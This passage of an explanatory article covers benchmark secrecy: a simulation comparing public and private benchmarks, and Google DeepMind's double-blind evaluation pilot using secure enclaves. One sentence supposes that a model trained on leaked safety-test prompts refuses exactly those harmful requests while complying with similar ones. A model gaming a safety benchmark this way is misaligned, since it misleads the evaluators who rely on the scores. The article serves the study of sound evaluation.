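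For each benchmark, the simulation takes a model's published score and subtracts the satisfaction of users whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. This gap is different from the one between public and hidden scores. When it is large and positive, the published score overstates how satisfied those users are.

In the runs where language models made the decisions, switching all 13 benchmarks from public to private narrowed this gap on ten of them. The gap widened in all ten runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

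The gap between score and satisfaction widens because the private benchmarks are assumed to weight the abilities somewhat differently from the public versions. Suppose a model's ability is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge. A public clinical benchmark that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 would score it at 0.67, while a private version that weights them equally would score it at 0.70. The score rises, but doctors who use the model are no better served, so the gap widens. On most of the other benchmarks, the new weights gave less weight to the models' strongest abilities, which lowered the scores and narrowed the gap.

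Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the private benchmarks kept the public weights. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, about as often as expected by chance, so secrecy alone had no consistent effect.

The companies' reactions also had little effect, at least when the companies followed fixed rules. Dave and colleagues scored the models from the end of these runs with both sets of weights, and the change of weights alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. The simulation therefore shows little sign of the broader investment that the economic models predict.

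A hidden set drawn at random from the same pool as the public one should measure the same abilities, so it resembles the version in which the weights stayed the same. The result for the 13 benchmarks is more relevant to hidden sets that differ from the public items, such as those of ARC-AGI-3. Dave and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test rather than a prediction. Their model has no separate mechanism for memorised answers, so it can't measure how much hiding a test helps by preventing exposure.

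### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

Testers who run a model through a company's API rely on the company's promise not to keep the questions. If the company sends its model to the testers instead, it has to trust them not to copy it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to keep both the questions and the model secret.

Google DeepMind announced the pilot, which used its small commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on August 27, 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. The MLCommons prompts belong to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, where exposure could be particularly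 misleading because a model trained on the test prompts might refuse exactly those harmful requests and still comply with similar ones.

The test relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the operator of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read what is inside. *Double Blind Evals (2026)*, the technical report on the pilot, explains that the enclave used an NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. The process has four main steps:

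1. Google supplies the model's parameters and the code that runs it. The evaluator supplies the prompts and the test code. Both use PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that coordinates the exchange.
2. The two sides approve the job before it runs.
3. The enclave runs the model on the prompts.
4. The evaluator obtains the results without seeing the model's parameters. Google sees neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

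The cloud service also produces cryptographic evidence that the model and the prompts stayed private. OpenMined had tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The new pilot was the first to protect both a company's commercial model and an evaluator's unpublished prompts.

This puts a technical barrier in place of a promise not to log the questions. Isaac and colleagues expect it to be especially useful for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments. A benchmark maker could also use it to test a commercial model on a fully private set, which the ARC Prize Foundation currently avoids doing through companies' APIs.

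Some trust is still necessary. The pilot ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on the enclave to protect their prompts from Google. Evaluators also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. Otherwise, a company could submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4.

Double-blind testing also doesn't correct errors in an answer key, and it may make them harder to find, because the company can't inspect the answers the evaluator marked wrong. It doesn't prevent selection bias either, if a company can enter many versions of a model and learn each score. Evaluators would still have to limit the number of entries or, like the Ladder, reveal less about each score.
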